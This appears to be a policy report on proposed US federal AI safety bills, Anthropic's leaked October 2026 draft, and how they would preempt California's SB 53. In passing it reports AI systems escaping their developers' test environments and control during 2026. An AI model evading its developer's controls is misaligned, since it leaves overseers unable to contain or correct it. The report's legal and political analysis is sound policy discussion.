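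The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have a licensed organisation judge at least every six months whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

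The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

The sponsors also rewrote the preemption clause, which now covers fewer subjects than in June but no longer expires. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and decide how their own agencies buy it. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies under the federal law.

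Part of the clause would bar states from requiring safety incident reports for any AI model, but the federal duty meant to replace state law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold, so it might not have to report an incident involving one of them to anyone. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. Defenders of state authority had warned of a similar gap on a larger scale.

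The bill is stricter than Anthropic's June framework in some ways. The framework would allow 15 days for an incident report and, like SB 53, would count loss of control only if someone was hurt. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. Under the bill, that incident could count as a loss of control even if no one was hurt.

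In other ways the bill is weaker. Its computing threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, its fines do not grow with a company's revenue, and it does nothing to protect whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the lack of whistleblower protections and the preemption clause in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. On a literal reading, the bill does not meet Anthropic's condition for overriding state law.

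The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. The public sources found for this report show no vote by the full House or Senate on the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

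### What would be left of SB 53

The effect of a preemption clause on SB 53 would depend heavily on the clause's wording. The table shows how each proposal would affect the law's main parts. The last column assumes that Congress has passed a federal law strong enough to satisfy Anthropic. Until then, Anthropic's terms would leave all of SB 53 in force.

| Part of SB 53 | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's terms, once met |
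|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Unenforceable for ten years | Mostly displaced for three years | Displaced | Displaced |
| Reports on new models | Unenforceable for ten years | May survive, because the duty arises at release | Displaced | Displaced |
| Incident reports | Unenforceable for ten years | Survive for released models | Displaced | Displaced |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Unenforceable for ten years | Unclear | Displaced | Displaced |
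| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives |

Some of these entries depend on how a court reads a few words. The June draft protects state rules on what happens after "deployment", which its preemption section defines as making a model available for use, without saying to whom. If that includes a company's own staff, California could keep asking about internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they were already in force. The sponsors' promise of a single national standard suggests that they meant to displace existing laws too, but the text could be clearer.

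The last two columns are almost identical. Anthropic's surgical preemption would protect state laws on children, consumers and many other subjects, but once its condition was met, it would remove nearly as much of SB 53 as the FRONTIER Act would. How well it protects SB 53 therefore depends almost entirely on that condition and on who decides whether a federal law has met it.

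## Does Anthropic's draft federal bill meet its own conditions?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would override state laws such as SB 53. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should do this only in exchange for federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in its Advanced AI Framework. The draft's rules are weaker, mainly on who may evaluate a model and when the government may stop one.

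### What the draft would do

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic took the numbers from California law.

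The Commerce Department could not give the order itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

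Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. The evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, without needing a licence or having to meet any federal standard. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found that one of the listed risks was imminent would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

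The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hashim names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the draft would displace. Under the draft, state legislatures and courts could also no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

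### Comparison with the June proposal

| Matter | Anthropic's June proposal | October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent; government publishes standards and explores licensing | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed, for the very largest developers |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing documents, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | An imminent catastrophic risk |
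| Who orders the block | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | A federal court | The Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days at first |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Displaced only if Congress takes over that function | Displaced | No equivalent ban |

The draft falls well short of Anthropic's June framework on evaluation. The framework only suggested that the government explore licensing, so a bill could meet its minimum without licences. But Anthropic also wanted published standards for evaluators, and government or pooled funding so that they would not depend on the companies they judged. The draft would let developers pay evaluators who had vouched for themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic had itself warned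 about this problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping".

The role of the courts is closer to the June proposal, which listed court enforcement among several ways to restrain an agency. The important change is that the risk must now be "imminent". In June, a significant risk of catastrophe would have been enough, as would an evaluation carried out with too little time or access. If an evaluator found that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the risk would be foreseeable, but Commerce might struggle to prove that it was imminent unless it knew of someone planning an attack. The new test is close to the exception for imminent catastrophic risks in Dempsey's 2024 letter.

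On preemption, the draft follows part of the June proposal. It would keep state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and it would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour, according to Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. But the June proposal would have displaced state law only where Congress had taken over the same function. The draft would displace state rules on outside evaluation without ever letting Commerce set standards for evaluators, which could leave no one in government able to set them.

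It is unclear how far the draft would limit other federal powers. Stanciuc reported that it bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it does not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Both could be right if the draft bars only suspensions for the catastrophic risks it lists. The question matters especially to Anthropic because the Commerce Department used export controls against its Fable model earlier in 2026, an action LawAI described as practically an order to withdraw the model from the public.

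### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Safety advocates mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker, and that the timing made this worse because the draft followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed stricter audits earlier. Their June discussion draft would have given licensed auditors full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

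Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the draft, Stanciuc reported. He pointed out that under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order blocking a model harder to get than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objected that Congress should not displace state safety laws without creating federal rules that can change over time.

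The critics are right about evaluators and the power to block. Both bills require an imminent risk before the government can stop a model, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model before a court ruled, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until a court agreed to block it. The critics' case is weaker on preemption, because the FRONTIER Act would displace most of the same state duties. Hashim also acknowledged that Anthropic's draft was better on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

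Anthropic first defended the draft, with a spokesperson telling Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on those policies. A few days later Cimino gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the text as a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices that had asked what it might look like as a bill, and said it did not contain everything Anthropic eventually wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

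Cimino conceded less on blocking. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace hazards, but he thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, replied that workplace safety law already lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He thought a dangerous model should be taken down before the legal argument, because some AI accidents could be irreversible.

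Amodei defended the use of courts again in a post on X on 7 December. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases may become careless and approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, includes a full translation of the post.

This is a reasonable point about agencies that approve products before sale, but under Anthropic's draft nobody would need approval to release a model, and Commerce would have to go to court to stop one. If Commerce prepared its case badly, the model would remain available. Congress could address both concerns by allowing a short suspension that ends unless a court upholds it, an option Anthropic included in its June framework.

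No revised bill had appeared in public by 8 December 2026, and Amodei was not sure that Anthropic would write one. He thought an informal framework might be more useful, since members of Congress could take ideas from it for their own bills. He had published five principles for legislation on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In the December post he listed what Anthropic would support:

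- internal risk assessments
- mandatory testing and audits
- evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build its successors
- delays to development or release when safety problems require them

Amodei added that federal law should "mainly" set a minimum that states could exceed. This is a bigger change than Cimino's promise to revise the wording. Even the June framework would have displaced much of SB 53 once Congress passed a strong enough law, while a federal minimum would leave SB 53 in force and let California add to it. But "mainly" leaves room for exceptions, which could matter as much as the bill's general rule.

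### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

Some evidence fits the claim that Anthropic supports regulation that disadvantages its competitors. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" it already followed, which left most of the new burden to competitors. When Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in 2026 of copying Claude's abilities through systematic prompting, some AI researchers suspected that it wanted the government to ban Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into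 Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that social media users raised the same worry in December about Anthropic's regulatory strategy and open-source competitors.

Amodei told Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also said Anthropic had proposed exempting smaller companies from SB 53. In his December 2026 post, he said he had read economic theory on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and had concluded that capture was real in some industries, but that critics were applying the idea to AI regulation in a way that made almost no sense.

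The exemption answers the concern about start-ups well but is less convincing for large developers of open models. These developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they would find it much harder to comply with a power to restrict models already in use. The claim that Anthropic invented the danger has also become harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack.

The October draft is some evidence against Sacks's theory, because a company trying to burden its rivals would have little reason to make audits cheap or blocking orders difficult. So is the lower computing threshold in Anthropic's June proposal, which would cover more of the company's own models. Data on compliance costs for companies of different sizes would be better evidence than guesses about motive. It would also help to know whether Anthropic's internal assessments rate the risks as highly as its public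 statements do.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a rival political action committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. Amodei says Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future as part of its fight against preemption. The donation was a public gift to candidates who wanted more regulation, though someone who already believes in regulatory capture can read it as an attempt to buy favourable rules. We can learn little from it about the terms Anthropic seeks once legislators start drafting.

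### The charge of weakening rules in private

Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite, that it praises strong rules in public and asks for weaker ones in private. They have distrusted its lobbying since at least 2024. In *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter called the company's proposal to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm "particularly concerning." But Anthropic had made that proposal in a public letter to the legislature. The October draft is stronger evidence for the charge because it was confidential and fell short of a public proposal made only four months earlier.

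Anthropic also had reasons to want a weaker government. The Next Web's report on the June proposal, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That seems likely to me, and it does not require bad faith. A company that had recently lost a model to an abrupt government order could sincerely believe that courts should control such orders and still write a rule that protects it too much.

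In December, Amodei said that Anthropic's private advocacy had always matched its published positions, but he took responsibility for the draft's overly broad preemption language and for packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to help congressional offices, not a serious effort to pass a law. This explanation is believable, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. His account also means that Anthropic showed legislators terms for overriding state safety laws that its chief executive had not read.

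His account of SB 1047 is more favourable to the company. He says he spent weeks working on the bill, tried to soften the industry's opposition, and rejected an investor's threat meant to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright. He also says he wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, apparently the one Dempsey signed, so Dempsey may not have devised its terms.

Amodei also says Anthropic drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that Wiener had to weaken it so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He credits the law's passage with helping Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and says the company played a key part in Illinois' law. If Anthropic published its SB 53 draft, outsiders could check the most important of these claims, that the draft was stronger than the law.

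Other private dealings are harder to judge. Online critics have alleged that Anthropic lobbied for preemption as early as December 2024, but they relied on unnamed sources, and at least one reader found the claim impossible to assess without more context. In *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* (2026), the news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on AI risks on hold. The episode would support Amodei if Anthropic wanted stronger safety rules or narrower preemption, but if it wanted weaker rules, the October draft would look less like a mistake. The company's written comments on that bill would probably clarify its position more than another public statement of principles.
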